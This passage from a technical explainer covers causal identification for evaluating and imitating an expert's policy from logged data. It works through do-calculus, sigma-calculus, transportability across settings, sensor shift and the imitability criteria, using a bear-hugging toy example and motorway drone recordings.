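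For example, suppose visitors cannot tell the bears apart. Whenever a visitor is nervous or the bear is a grizzly, a ranger rings a bell that the visitor doesn't hear. Half the visitors are nervous, whichever bear they meet. Calm visitors hug 80 per cent of the time, and nervous ones 20 per cent. The log records the bell, the action and the utility, but not the type of bear or whether the visitor was nervous.

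Across all visits, hugging is unrelated to the type of bear, so recorded hugs average the correct 0.25. But evaluating a target policy that depends on the bell requires the value of hugging when it rings. Two thirds of those visits involve a grizzly, so the true value is 0. Recorded hugs in those visits average −0.25 instead, because a visitor who hugged was probably calm, and only a grizzly makes the bell ring for a calm visitor. No sequence of the three rules removes do(hug) from this conditional effect. The diagram and the log determine the value of always hugging, but not the value of hugging only when the bell is silent.

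This difficulty once misled specialists. In 1995, Pearl and the statistician James Robins analysed a plan with a treatment x₁, then a test result z, then a treatment x₂. One hidden factor influences both x₁ and z, and another influences both z and the outcome. If the plan fixes both treatments in advance, its effect is identifiable:

P(y | do(x₁), do(x₂)) = Σ_z P(z | x₁) · P(y | x₁, x₂, z)

The effect is not identifiable if x₂ responds to the test. Tian's analysis in *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* indicated this, and Correa and Bareinboim (2019) proved it in *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions*. For years, the accepted view had been that the effect remained identifiable in this case.

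### Sequences of decisions

Sequences are straightforward when the log records everything that influenced the expert's actions. For two decisions, with observations z₁ and z₂ before them,

E[Y | do(π)] = Σ P(z₁) · π₁(x₁ | z₁) · P(z₂ | z₁, x₁) · π₂(x₂ | z₁, x₁, z₂) · E[Y | z₁, x₁, z₂, x₂]

where the sum runs over all observations and actions. This is the g-formula, which Robins derived in 1986. The target policy supplies the two π factors, and the log supplies the rest.

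If the log leaves out some of those influences, a natural approach is to extend Pearl's treatment of single decisions. The utility of a sequential policy can be computed from two quantities: the effect of the actions on the outcome given the observations, P(y | do(x), z), and the effect of the actions on the observations, P(z | do(x)). Pearl suggested identifying both, which Tian shows is sufficient but not necessary for identifying the policy's utility.

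Tian's counterexample has three treatments, and the new plan sets each one using the result of its own test, so that xᵢ = gᵢ(zᵢ). The outcome depends directly only on x₁, x₃ and z₃. In the log, x₃ depended on both x₂ and z₃. Treatment x₁ influenced test z₂, and the two also shared a hidden cause. Another hidden cause influenced both x₂ and z₃.

The effect on the outcome, given all three tests, is simply P(y | x₁, x₃, z₃), which the log provides. The effect on the tests is

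P(z₁, z₂, z₃ | do(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = P(z₁) · P(z₃) · P(z₂ | do(x₁))

The last factor is not identifiable, because of the hidden cause that x₁ and z₂ share. Pearl's approach therefore fails at this point. But under the new plan, the second test affects only the second treatment, and the second treatment no longer affects anything relevant, since the plan chooses x₃ from z₃ alone. When we sum over z₂, the problematic factor adds up to 1 and disappears:

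P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(z₁) · P(z₃) · P(y | x₁ = g₁(z₁), x₃ = g₃(z₃), z₃)

where the sum runs over z₁ and z₃. Tian's general method is to draw the diagram as it would be under the new policy and keep only the observations that still influence the outcome. It is then enough to identify the joint effect of the actions on those observations and the outcome. Tian conjectured that this condition was also necessary, which Correa and Bareinboim proved in 2019.

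### Rules for policies

The three rules of do-calculus deal with fixed actions, so to evaluate a policy we have to break it up into actions and then reassemble it. *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) develops σ-calculus to work with policies directly. Here σ stands for the rule that chooses the action, which can be the expert's own rule, a constant, a function of recorded variables, or a set of probabilities such as π(a | z). P(y; σ) is the probability of y when σ is used to choose the action.

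Rule 1 of σ-calculus again removes uninformative observations, with the check made on the diagram under σ. The other two rules say when one policy can replace another, σ′, without changing a probability:

- P(y | a, w; σ) = P(y | a, w; σ′) if W d-separates Y from A after we delete the arrows out of A.
- P(y | w; σ) = P(y | w; σ′) if W d-separates Y from A after we delete the arrows into A, or without deleting them if A influences W.

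Both conditions must hold in the diagram under σ and in the diagram under σ′. Setting an action to a constant only removes arrows, but a new policy can add them by responding to information the expert ignored. If every policy is either a constant or the expert's own, σ-calculus reduces to do-calculus.

Correa and Bareinboim use the example of a measure that cuts smoking among people under 21 by 90 per cent. In their diagram, a person's risk factors z determine whether they smoke, x, while age w affects both the risk factors and the chance of cancer, y. The formula for the measure is

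P(y; σ) = Σ P(z, w) · P*(x | z, w) · P(y | x, z, w)

where P* gives the new smoking rates and the sum runs over x, z and w. For a complete ban, adjusting for the risk factors alone would be enough. The age-based measure makes smoking depend on age as well, and age affects cancer, so the formula has to include it.

The same reasoning applies to small changes in the bear expert's habits. Suppose training halves the rate at which the expert hugs grizzlies, from 10 to 5 per cent. The first replacement rule lets us take the utility of each action with each bear from the old log, and the second lets us keep the old frequencies of bears. The new average utility is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.4375, up from 0.425.

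In σ-calculus, observing an action under a policy differs from setting it. Under a policy that hugs only teddies, E[Y | hug; σ] is 1, because a hug is evidence of a teddy. But the policy's value, E[Y; σ], is 0.5.

Correa and Bareinboim also provide an algorithm that searches for a formula and can combine data sets gathered under different known policies. It breaks the target quantity into factors, one for each group of variables linked by hidden causes. For each factor, it looks for a data set in which nobody intervened on that group, then inserts the new policy's action probabilities. In one of their examples, the policy's effect can't be identified from the expert's log alone, but it can be identified after adding data from an experiment on a different variable.

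### What it means for the rules to be complete

If a search for a derivation fails, either the effect is not identifiable or the rules are too weak to find the formula. In *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, first presented in 2006, Shpitser and Pearl (2012) ruled out the second possibility for the standard problem, in which the diagram and the full joint distribution of its recorded variables are known. They showed that do-calculus is complete for effects of the form P(y | do(x)) and P(y | do(x), z), meaning that if such an effect is identifiable, some sequence of the three rules and ordinary probability algebra produces a formula for it.

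So when no such sequence exists, there must be two models that share the diagram and the data but give different values for the effect. No other method can then recover the effect without further assumptions.

Such a pair of models fits the clinic's log when ages are left out. In their general proof, Shpitser and Pearl build similar pairs from hidden coin flips. They also describe exactly which pattern in a diagram, called a hedge, makes such pairs possible.

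Tian and Pearl give a simpler test for a single action. The action's joint effect on all the other recorded variables is identifiable if and only if no chain of two-headed arrows connects the action to a variable that it directly influences. When the forest log omits the bear, A ↔ Y is such a chain, so the effect is not identifiable. In the foggy forest, the action directly influences only contact, and no such chain connects it to contact, so the effect is identifiable. In the example with the bell, the chain A ↔ bell ↔ Y makes the joint effect on the bell and utility unidentifiable, although the effect on utility alone is identifiable.

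The completeness of do-calculus is a result about diagrams, and it holds only if the diagram is right. Pearl noted in 1994 that one can always calculate upper and lower limits for an unidentifiable effect, and that for some distributions the limits coincide, which determines the effect. Further assumptions, such as a linear relationship between variables, can also determine an effect that the diagram alone does not.

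### Logs that record different variables

In his lecture *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) said that the completeness proofs and the algorithms based on them had settled the problem of identifying causal effects without assumptions about the form of the functions. But those proofs assumed particular kinds of data. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) gives the first general definition of completeness and shows that do-calculus is incomplete for arbitrary collections of data sets.

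Under their definition, do-calculus is complete for a type of problem if it can derive a formula for every identifiable effect. They confirm that it is complete for a single log of all the recorded variables. It is also complete for collections of experiments in which each experiment sets every recorded variable it does not measure. But it is not complete when different data sets may cover different variables.

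Their counterexample has no interventions. A hidden factor influences both x and z, x influences w, and z influences t. One log records x and z, another x and t, and a third z and w. The problem is to find P(w, t), although no log records w and t together.

The diagram implies that P(w, t) = Σ_x P(w | x) · P(x, t). The second log contains P(x, t), but no log contains P(w | x), and sometimes many candidates for it fit the data. Let q(w | x) be any candidate that reproduces the third log, so that Σ_x P(x, z) · q(w | x) = P(z, w). Then

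Σ_x q(w | x) · P(x, t) = Σ_z P(t | z) · Σ_x P(x, z) · q(w | x) = Σ_z P(t | z) · P(z, w)

P(w, t) no longer depends on the candidate, so an analyst can solve the equations for any candidate and use it to get the right answer.

Do-calculus cannot take this route. A derivation has to end in one formula that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides the recorded probabilities, and the formula has to work for every model that fits the diagram. Kivva and colleagues examine models where each variable is equally often 1 or −1. In these models, the correlation between w and t is

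corr(x, t) · corr(z, w) / corr(x, z)

For example, correlations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.05. If x and z are independent, all three correlations are 0 and the formula becomes 0/0, but w and t are then also independent and the correct answer is 0. Kivva and colleagues prove that no other formula of this type avoids the problem.

The obstacle in these models is a single special case, which can be overcome by solving linear equations. The result matters more for interpreting a failed search. Data about an expert often come in pieces, such as one log of what drivers saw and did and another of what they did and how much fuel they used. Any formula that a do-calculus search over such logs finds is correct, but the new policy's utility may be identifiable even if the search finds none. Proving that it is not identifiable requires constructing two models that fit every log but give the new policy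 different utilities. No general procedure is known for deciding such cases.

### Assumptions behind each formula

All the formulas assume that the diagram omits no real influence, that the new policy changes nothing except how someone chooses the actions, and that the log is large enough to estimate the probabilities in them. They also rely on these more specific assumptions:

| Formula | What the log records | What the diagram excludes | What occurs in the data |
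|---|---|---|---|
| Back-door adjustment | Variables that block every back-door path, none of them downstream of the action | Hidden confounders that leave a back-door path open | The new action, for every combination of values of these variables |
| Importance weighting | Variables that block every back-door path, and enough information to work out the expert's action probabilities | Hidden confounders that leave a back-door path open | Every action the target policy may take, in the same circumstances |
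| Front-door adjustment | An intermediate variable that transmits the action's whole effect | Any direct effect of the action on utility, and any hidden factor that directly influences the intermediate variable and also affects the action or utility | Each of the expert's actions, with every intermediate value that the new action can produce |
| Single decision that responds to z | z, and whatever else is needed to identify P(y given do(a) and z) | Hidden paths between action and utility that conditioning opens and no other recorded variable can deal with | Every action the target policy may take at each value of z |
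| g-formula for sequences | Everything that influenced each of the expert's decisions | Hidden causes of the expert's actions | Every action the target policy may take, after every history it can reach |
| Tian's three-treatment formula | z₁, z₃, x₁, x₃ and the outcome | Any effect of x₂ or z₂ on the outcome under the new plan, and hidden confounding of the outcome with x₁, x₃ or z₃ | The plan's choices of x₁ and x₃, together with each value of z₃ |

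## What if the setting changes along with the policy?

Developers often train an agent on demonstrations from one place and deploy it in another. A new forest, for example, may have a different mix of bears, or bears that react differently to a hug. Pearl and Bareinboim developed transportability theory to transfer experimental results from one population to another. Developers can also use it to work out which parts of an expert's log still apply when the setting changes.

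### Marking the differences

The source is the place that supplied the data, and the target is the place where the agent will act. A star marks probabilities in the target, as in P*(y). A selection diagram is the causal diagram that both places share, with a separate square node S pointing into each variable whose function or background influences might differ between them. Each S works as a switch between source and target, so P*(y | do(a)) equals P(y | do(a), s*), where s* is the switches' setting for the target.

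Missing arrows again represent the assumptions. A variable with no selection node is assumed to work the same way in both settings. If every variable has a selection node, the settings share no mechanisms and the source data are useless.

A change in an unrecorded variable can require several nodes. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2025) describes heart patients in two cities who differ in unrecorded habits such as diet and exercise. These habits influence both blood pressure and the use of a diabetes drug, so both variables get a node. Similarly, if the forest log omits the bear and the mix of bears changes, nodes must point at both the action and the utility.

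Pearl and Bareinboim assume that observations and experimental results are available from the source, but only observations from the target. An effect is transportable if it has the same value in the target under every model that fits the selection diagram and this information. Demonstrations include no experiments, so they provide less information than the definition assumes is available from the source.

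### A different way of choosing actions

Suppose the only selection node points at the action. The target has the same bears, and they respond to hugs in the same way, but someone else decides whom to hug. When we set the action, we delete all the arrows into it, including the one from S. Nothing then connects S to the utility, so rule 1 of do-calculus lets us drop it:

P*(y | do(a)) = P(y | do(a), s*) = P(y | do(a))

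The effect is directly transportable, meaning it has the same value in both settings. For any observation z made before acting, P(y | do(a), z) is also the same in both settings, and therefore the utility of any policy that responds to z is too.

Replacing an expert with an imitator is exactly this kind of change, because the forest stays the same and only the mechanism that picks the actions is new. It is tempting to conclude that the expert's records apply to the imitator. But the result concerns E[Y | do(hug)], whereas the records contain E[Y | hug], which depends on who was choosing:

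| Who chooses | Teddies hugged | Grizzlies hugged | Average utility of recorded hugs | E[Y given do(hug)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Less skilled expert | 60% | 20% | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Imitator that cannot see the bear | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before transporting the effect, an analyst with the expert's log has to get from 0.85 to 0.25. The selection diagram does not help with that step, but back-door adjustment can recover 0.25 if the log records the bear. If the effect is unidentifiable in the source, direct transportability does not help. A randomised trial in the source would have given 0.25 immediately, which is why a theorem about experiments does not have to include how people chose before.

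Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, treat the two steps separately for this reason. They note that the effect transports directly from a source that differs from the target only in how actions are chosen, but they still need extra variables to find the effect within a confounded source.

### A different mix of circumstances

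Now suppose that the log records the bear B, and that the new forest has more teddies. The only selection node points at B. We begin by splitting the effect by bear:

P*(y | do(a)) = Σ_b P(y | do(a), b, s*) · P(b | do(a), s*)

After we delete the arrows into the action, the only path from S to the utility is S → B → Y, which B blocks. Rule 1 therefore removes s* from the first factor. Rule 3 removes do(a) from the second, because a hug cannot change which bear was there. The result is the transport formula:

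P*(y | do(a)) = Σ_b P(y | do(a), b) · P*(b)

A set of variables is s-admissible if, after we delete the arrows into the action, the set and the action together d-separate the selection nodes from the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim prove that the formula holds for any s-admissible set if its variables were recorded in both settings and the action does not influence them.

If 80 per cent of the bears in the new forest are teddies, blind hugging there is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7. That beats staying at home for 0.6, although staying at home was better in the old forest. Blind hugging becomes the better choice above about 73 per cent teddies, so counting the bears in the new forest is enough to choose between the two, without hugging any. An agent that carried over the old value of 0.25 would stay at home and get 0.1 less per visit than it would by hugging blindly.

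Liao and colleagues point out that if an agent sees its circumstances and can respond to each separately, the best action in each stays the same however common they become. An agent that sees the bear should hug teddies and run from grizzlies in either forest. But this policy earns 0.5 in the old forest and 0.8 in the new one, so leaving home is worthwhile only in the new forest. The formula also requires positivity, which fails if polar bears live in the new forest, because the old log has no evidence about hugging them.

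Sometimes the agent cannot see the circumstances in the target. Deng, Kyrki and Baumann (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability*, study a source log that records both the circumstances and a proxy for them, while an agent in the target sees only the proxy. Suppose that microphones in the old forest picked up a growl from 90 per cent of grizzlies and 20 per cent of teddies. In the new forest, they pick up a growl on 34 per cent of visits. If each kind of bear growls as often as before,

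P*(grizzly) = (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.2

The value of hugging after a growl does not transport directly. It rises from −0.23 in the old forest to 0.21 in the new one, where grizzlies are rarer and a growl is therefore weaker evidence of one. An agent that kept the old rule of running from growls would average 0.63 in the new forest, while one that always hugged would average 0.70.

In simulations, Deng and colleagues found that agents that reused such proxy-based values kept losing utility at a steady rate, while agents that started with no data lost less and less. This harm from reusing old data is called negative transfer. The researchers' own method recalculates the values with the transport formula. When the proxy is an image, it uses a neural network to infer the circumstances. It learned faster than methods that ignored the old data.

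All of this depends on putting the selection node in the right place. Growls would also fall to 34 per cent if the new forest had the same mix of bears as the old one but the bears were quieter. Blind hugging would then be worth 0.25 instead of 0.7. Pearl and Bareinboim give a similar example, in which doctors want to use the results of a Los Angeles medical trial in New York. Language skills differ between the cities, and the treatment's effect depends on age, which nobody recorded. The trial's average effect applies unchanged if New Yorkers only acquire the skills younger, but it may not if they are older, and the recorded variables are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

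A selection node can also point at something that the action influences. In the foggy forest, an attempted hug affects utility only through contact with the bear, and thicker fog changes only how often attempts lead to contact. With M for contact, the transport formula becomes

P*(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(y | do(a), m) · P*(m | a)

Contact is still worth 0.25. If attempted hugs now make contact 60 per cent of the time instead of 80, an attempt is worth 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, down from 0.20. We need records of attempts and contacts from the new forest, but not of utility. Pearl and Bareinboim derive this formula for a drug that works partly through a biological marker, in a new population where the marker responds differently to the drug.

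### A different response to the same action

Suppose instead that the new forest has the old mix of bears, but nobody knows how they respond to hugs. The selection node now points directly at the utility. No set of variables can block a direct arrow, so no s-admissible set exists and the old log's average utilities no longer apply.

To answer the question, we need utility data from the new forest. If those data have no hidden confounder, observations alone are enough, and we don't need data from the old forest. Pearl and Bareinboim call this trivial transportability. If there is a hidden confounder, we have to record it, use another method such as front-door adjustment, or run an experiment in the new forest.

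Selection diagrams are coarse, because a selection node marks the whole utility function as changed even if only part of it has. Suppose we know that teddies respond as before and only grizzlies differ. If hugging a grizzly is now worth g, blind hugging is worth 0.5 + 0.5g, which beats staying at home when g is above 0.2. We then need new data only on grizzly hugs. These data may be scarce, since an expert like the old one would hug a grizzly on only one visit in twenty. Pearl and Bareinboim call their analysis a worst case for this reason, and note that assumptions about the form of the functions would allow transport in more cases.

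### What the completeness result settles

Diagrams with several selection nodes can require long derivations. The aim is to rewrite P(y | do(a), s*) until s* appears only in factors that contain no do. Experiments in the source then supply the factors without s*, and observations of the target supply the rest. One of Pearl and Bareinboim's formulas combines two experimental quantities from the source with two observed quantities from the target, and does not require measuring two other variables in the diagram.

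*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) proves that an effect is transportable if and only if the selection diagram lacks a particular pattern of arrows. Its algorithm returns a correct transport formula whenever one exists.

For someone who has only demonstrations, a negative answer from this algorithm is more informative than a positive one. If experiments in the source would not determine the effect, demonstrations won't either. A positive answer, however, assumes that the experiments are available. When the bear is unrecorded and the selection node points at the action, the algorithm correctly returns P(y | do(a)), which the demonstrations do not provide. Lee, Correa and Bareinboim published an algorithm in 2020 that accounts for which experiments are available in each of several sources. Park and Lee build on that work,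 as do Liao and colleagues.

### When demonstrator and learner have different sensors

An expert, the camera recording the expert and the agent learning from the recording may all receive different information about the same scene. Etesami and Geiger (2020), in *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*, analyse this problem, assuming that states and actions still produce outcomes in the same way.

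They use the example of a drone filming a motorway. A car in the slow lane indicates, the driver behind it in the fast lane brakes, and the car pulls out. The drone does not capture the indicator light. In its footage, the slower car pulls out only when the other driver brakes, so an agent could wrongly learn that accelerating will keep the slower car in its lane.

Etesami and Geiger's solution requires knowing how the recording sensor responds to each state. Let x be the state and r the recorded reading. If the reading depends only on the state, then

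P(r, a, y) = Σ_x P(r | x) · P(x, a, y)

The left-hand side comes from the log and P(r | x) comes from the sensor's characteristics, which leaves a set of linear equations in the unknown P(x, a, y).

Suppose that the old forest's log recorded growls instead of the type of bear, and that we know from elsewhere that grizzlies growl 90% of the time and teddy bears 20%. Of the 500 hugs, 135 came with a growl. If G of the hugs were with grizzlies, then 0.9·G + 0.2·(500 − G) = 135, so G = 50. The 500 hugs earned 425 in total, and those with a growl earned 67.5. If the grizzly hugs earned U in total, then 0.9·U + 0.2·(425 − U) = 67.5, so U = −25. That is −0.5 per grizzly hug, which leaves 1 per teddy hug. The 550 growls across all 1,000 visits imply 500 grizzlies, so blind hugging is worth 0.25 per visit. Adjusting for growls as though they were the type of bear would have given 0.72.

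If the sensor has fewer distinct readings than there are states, many solutions fit, and Etesami and Geiger give an algorithm that computes the whole set. They also offer a shortcut that averages the recorded outcomes over the readings each state tends to produce. Its error is at most the mutual information between state and outcome given the action and the reading, so it works well when the reading reveals nearly everything relevant to the outcome. Growls reveal too little, so with them the shortcut gives hugging a grizzly a value of 0.55 instead of −0.5.

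For imitation, Etesami and Geiger look for a policy that reproduces the expert's joint distribution of actions and outcomes in each state. An imitator with the same sensors as the expert should follow the expert's own policy. Similar equations can recover that policy from the footage if they have a unique solution. An imitator that cannot see the indicator light and copies how often the driver braked will sometimes accelerate just as the other car pulls out.

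The researchers tested their estimates of action effects on drone recordings of German motorways. The action was a car's acceleration, and the outcome was the acceleration of the car behind it 1.5 seconds later. They replaced the recorded state with a randomly transformed and noisy version so they could check the results against the original. Given enough data, their exact method for linear relationships was more accurate than the shortcut, although its estimates varied more. The researchers knew exactly how this artificial sensor behaved, but users of a real sensor would have to measure its behaviour.

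### Combining several sources

It is enough for each of the target's mechanisms to match in at least one source, even if no single source matches them all. Suppose nobody has counted the bears in the new forest, but a nearby reserve is known to have the same mix, with 80 per cent teddies. The reserve's grizzlies are tame, so hugging one is worth 0. Blind hugging is worth 0.25 in the old forest and 0.8 in the reserve. Combining the old forest's utilities with the reserve's mix of bears gives 0.7, the correct value for the new forest.

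Park and Lee use this idea to give a bandit algorithm a head start. They break an action's expected reward into factors, as Correa and Bareinboim's algorithm does. A factor transports from a source if none of its variables has a selection node for that source and the source's data identify it. In one of their examples, which has two other variables B and C besides the action and the reward,

P*(y | do(a)) = Σ_{b,c} P₁(c | a, b) · P₂(b, y | do(a), do(c))

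Neither P₁ nor P₂ would be enough alone. P₁ comes from an ordinary log in a place where people chose A differently. P₂ comes from an experiment that set both A and C in a place where C normally works differently.

If a factor does not transport, Park and Lee calculate a range for the expected reward instead. They adapt a standard type of bandit algorithm that repeatedly tries the action with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward. Their version keeps each estimate within the action's range and discards any action whose range is entirely below another's. They prove that the algorithm's total shortfall from the best action grows more slowly than the number of trials, and that this guarantee depends on how informative the earlier data are.

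Liao and colleagues choose a policy without any trials in the target, using two logs that both have hidden confounders. In their basic model, the reward depends on the recorded circumstances x, the action a and another variable w that the action does not affect. One source has the target's reward mechanism but a different distribution of w. The other has the target's distribution of w but different rewards. The expected reward in the target is

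g(a, x) = E₂[h(W, a, x) | x], where h(w, a, x) = E₁[Y | do(a), do(w), x]

If w is the bear, this is the calculation that combined the forest and the reserve. Liao and colleagues recover h with instruments, because the confounding means that averaging the first source's log would not give it. Instruments are recorded variables that shift a and w, are unrelated to the hidden confounders, and affect the reward only through a and w. The instruments must also vary in enough ways to rule out every other candidate for h. In a second model, where the action does affect w, the method also needs proxies for the confounders.

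Their algorithm considers every estimate of g that fits the data reasonably well and picks the policy whose worst-case value across those estimates is highest. If linear functions of a fixed number of features can represent h and g, the chosen policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the smaller data set. The shortfall can be larger when the logs rarely contain the situations and actions that the best policy would produce. For sequences of decisions, the bound on the shortfall also grows with the square of the number of decisions. The proof for sequences makes stronger assumptions, including that the next state has Gaussian noise of known size and that the hidden confounder does not influence w.

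Liao and colleagues tested the method in simulations where they knew the correct answers. For single decisions, its error in estimating the value of actions fell from about 1.7 with 250 records per source to 0.085 with 16,000. For sequences of five decisions, the utility it lost relative to the best policy fell from 0.119 with 1,000 recorded sequences per source to 0.005 with 32,000. Versions that left out part of the method stopped improving at these levels:

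| Version | Error in action values, one decision | Utility lost, five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources, no instruments | 0.30 | 0.055 |
| Only the source with the target's rewards, with instruments | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Only the source with the target's distribution of w, with instruments | 0.37 | not tested |
| Both logs pooled, no causal adjustment | 0.31 | 0.44 |

For single decisions, the version that adjusted properly for confounding but used a source with the wrong rewards performed worst, even worse than pooling the logs with no adjustment. As sequences got longer, the losses of the incomplete versions grew, while those of the full method stayed flat.

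The simulations satisfied the method's main assumptions by design, so they show that it works when the instruments are valid and the selection diagram is correct. Losses increased when the researchers used weaker instruments and when they used rewards that their fitted functions could not represent. The two versions that used a single source indicate how an error in the selection diagram affects the results. Each treats a mechanism that differs in the target as though it were the same, which in effect leaves out a selection node, and more data from that source did not remove the resulting error.

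## What if the expert's utility was never recorded?

The methods so far all require recorded utilities. Without them, a policy's expected utility cannot be identified, whatever the causal diagram. Zhang and colleagues show that replacing a model's utility function can change the policy's expected utility without changing the recorded data.

They therefore aim only to find a policy that earns as much utility as the expert. If we have reason to believe that the expert does well, such a policy also does well, and we may be able to find one without knowing what the utility is.

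### Matching the expert

An expert's performance is imitable if the records determine a policy π that the imitator can follow and for which

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every model that fits the diagram. Here P(y) is the distribution of the expert's utility, so the imitator has to match more than the average.

In the easiest case, the imitator sees everything that influenced the expert's choice. Behaviour cloning then works. Zhang and colleagues also cover imitators that see less, or see different things. A set of variables Z satisfies their π-backdoor criterion if

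- the imitator can see every variable in Z before acting;
- Z d-separates the action from utility after we delete the arrows out of the action.

They prove that the expert's performance is imitable if and only if some set Z satisfies this criterion. The imitator should then take each action as often as the expert did given Z, so that π(a | z) = P(a | z).

To see why the criterion is sufficient, split the expert's performance by circumstances and action:

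P(y) = Σ P(z) · P(a | z) · P(y | a, z)

In the sum for the expert's performance, Rule 2 of do-calculus replaces P(y | a, z) with P(y | do(a), z). The imitator's performance is the same sum with π(a | z) in place of P(a | z), so the two performances are equal if the imitator copies P(a | z). The unknown factor P(y | do(a), z) then has the same weight in both sums, so it does not need to be known.

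In the forest, an imitator that can see the bear meets the criterion. By copying the expert, it hugs 90 per cent of teddies and 10 per cent of grizzlies and gets the expert's average utility of 0.425. It would still match the expert if hugs had very different utilities. An imitator that cannot see the bear fails the criterion because the path A ← bear → Y stays open. Its average utility is 0.25 times its rate of hugging, so it is at most 0.25.

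To prove that the criterion is necessary, Zhang and colleagues construct a model in which imitation fails for every diagram that fails the criterion. They place fair coins along the open path and let each coin affect utility by two routes that cancel out, so the expert always gets the best outcome. When an imitator chooses the action, it breaks one of the routes, and it cannot infer from what it observes how the coin landed. Its utility is then a coin toss under every policy. So "not imitable" means that imitation fails in at least one model that fits the diagram, and it may fail only slightly in the real one.

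### The tail light

The drone footage of motorway traffic shows how this happens. Let Z stand for the recorded positions and speeds, L for the front car's tail light, which the drone cannot see, and A for the driver's acceleration. Zhang and colleagues reduce each to 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same, and ¬ swaps 0 and 1. Z and a hidden factor U are independent fair coins, and

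L ← Z ⊕ U

A ← Z ⊕ ¬L

Y ← A ⊕ Z ⊕ L

The four equally likely cases are:

| Z | U | Tail light L | Driver's action A | Driver's utility | Utility of the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The driver always scores 1. But for either value of Z, the driver takes each action half the time, so a perfect clone of P(a | z) picks between them at random and scores 0.5 on average. No other policy based on Z does better, because Z carries no information about U, which determines the right action. If the tail light influenced the driver but had no effect of its own on utility, Z would satisfy the criterion and the clone would match the driver.

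An imitator sometimes doesn't need the expert's own inputs. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) gives an example in which a human driver reacts to the horns of surrounding cars, while the imitator has cameras but no microphone. The positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side determine whether a horn sounds, so an imitator that sees all three can infer what the driver heard. Without the side camera, the imitator scores 0.5, while the driver scores 1.

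Extra inputs can also make an imitator worse. Zhang and colleagues tested this with motorway recordings that they modified to include the braking of a car on the left. The tail light influenced both the driver and the left-hand car, and hidden weather influenced both utility and that car's braking. The braking is therefore a collider, and conditioning on it opens a path between the driver's action and utility. The sum of absolute differences from the expert's distribution of utility was 0.0018 for an imitator that ignored the braking and 0.2937 for one that used every available input.

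### Matching and evaluating are separate problems

Imitability does not imply that we can evaluate other policies. Suppose the diagram is A → M → Y, with no hidden confounder, and the utility Y was never recorded. An imitator that copies the expert's overall action frequencies reproduces the expert's distribution of M, and therefore of Y. But we cannot calculate the utility of a different policy, because we don't know P(y | m).

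Being able to evaluate policies does not imply imitability either. If we add a hidden confounder of A and Y to that diagram and the log now records utility, we have the setting of the foggy forest, where front-door adjustment gives 0.20 for an attempted hug and 0.05 for an attempt to run. The expert averages 0.305, but an imitator that cannot tell the bears apart gets at most 0.20. We can calculate its shortfall exactly but cannot remove it. Zhang and colleagues give a model with the same diagram and a larger gap, in which the expert always scores 1 and every imitator averages 0.5.

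### Using the recorded probabilities

The π-backdoor criterion depends only on the diagram. Even if a diagram fails the criterion, imitation may still be possible for the particular probabilities in the log. Zhang and colleagues call this practical imitability.

In their example, which uses the foggy forest's diagram but records utility, the expert's rates of choosing action 0 and of succeeding are each 82 per cent. Front-door adjustment gives a success probability of 0.82 for action 0 and 0.18 for action 1. An imitator that always takes action 0 therefore matches the expert, while a clone that copies the expert's action frequencies succeeds only 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 70 per cent of the time.

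If the log doesn't record utility, a set of recorded variables called a surrogate can sometimes be used instead. The action must affect utility only through the surrogate, and there must be no other open path between a change of policy and utility. Any policy that reproduces the expert's distribution of the surrogate then also reproduces the expert's distribution of utility.

Suppose that the foggy forest's log records injuries instead of utility, that only contact with a grizzly causes them, and that utility depends in some unknown way on whether the visitor is injured. The expert comes home injured from 13 per cent of visits. Front-door adjustment gives an injury rate of 40 per cent for attempted hugs and 10 per cent for attempts to run. The imitator needs a probability of hugging that solves

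π(hug) · 0.4 + (1 − π(hug)) · 0.1 = 0.13

so it should try to hug on 10 per cent of visits. A clone would try on 50 per cent and come home injured from a quarter of them. Always running would reduce injuries further, but that is an improvement only if injuries are bad, which the log does not establish.

The equation can also have no solution. If utility also depends on hugging teddies, the surrogate has to distinguish contact with teddies from contact with grizzlies. The expert touches teddies on 37 per cent of visits and grizzlies on 13 per cent, but an imitator that cannot tell them apart touches both equally often.

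Solving for a policy requires knowing how each candidate would affect the surrogate, which is sometimes possible only for a restricted class of policies. Responding to a certain observation may open a path, as the ranger's bell did, while the effects of policies that ignore that observation remain identifiable. Zhang and colleagues call a surrogate together with such a class an imitation instrument. Their algorithm searches for an instrument and then for a policy in the class that matches the expert. Any policy it returns is correct, but they do not prove that it always finds one when one exists.

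They tried this on a task where the action selects a handwritten 0 or 1, and the image then influences a recorded surrogate. The front-door sum is hard to compute directly with images, so they trained neural networks to reproduce the log in a way that fits the diagram, then searched for a policy inside this artificial model. This is valid because an identifiable quantity has the same value in every model that fits both the log and the diagram. The resulting policy's utility distribution was 0.0634 away from the expert's, compared with 0.1900 for cloning.

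### Several decisions in a row

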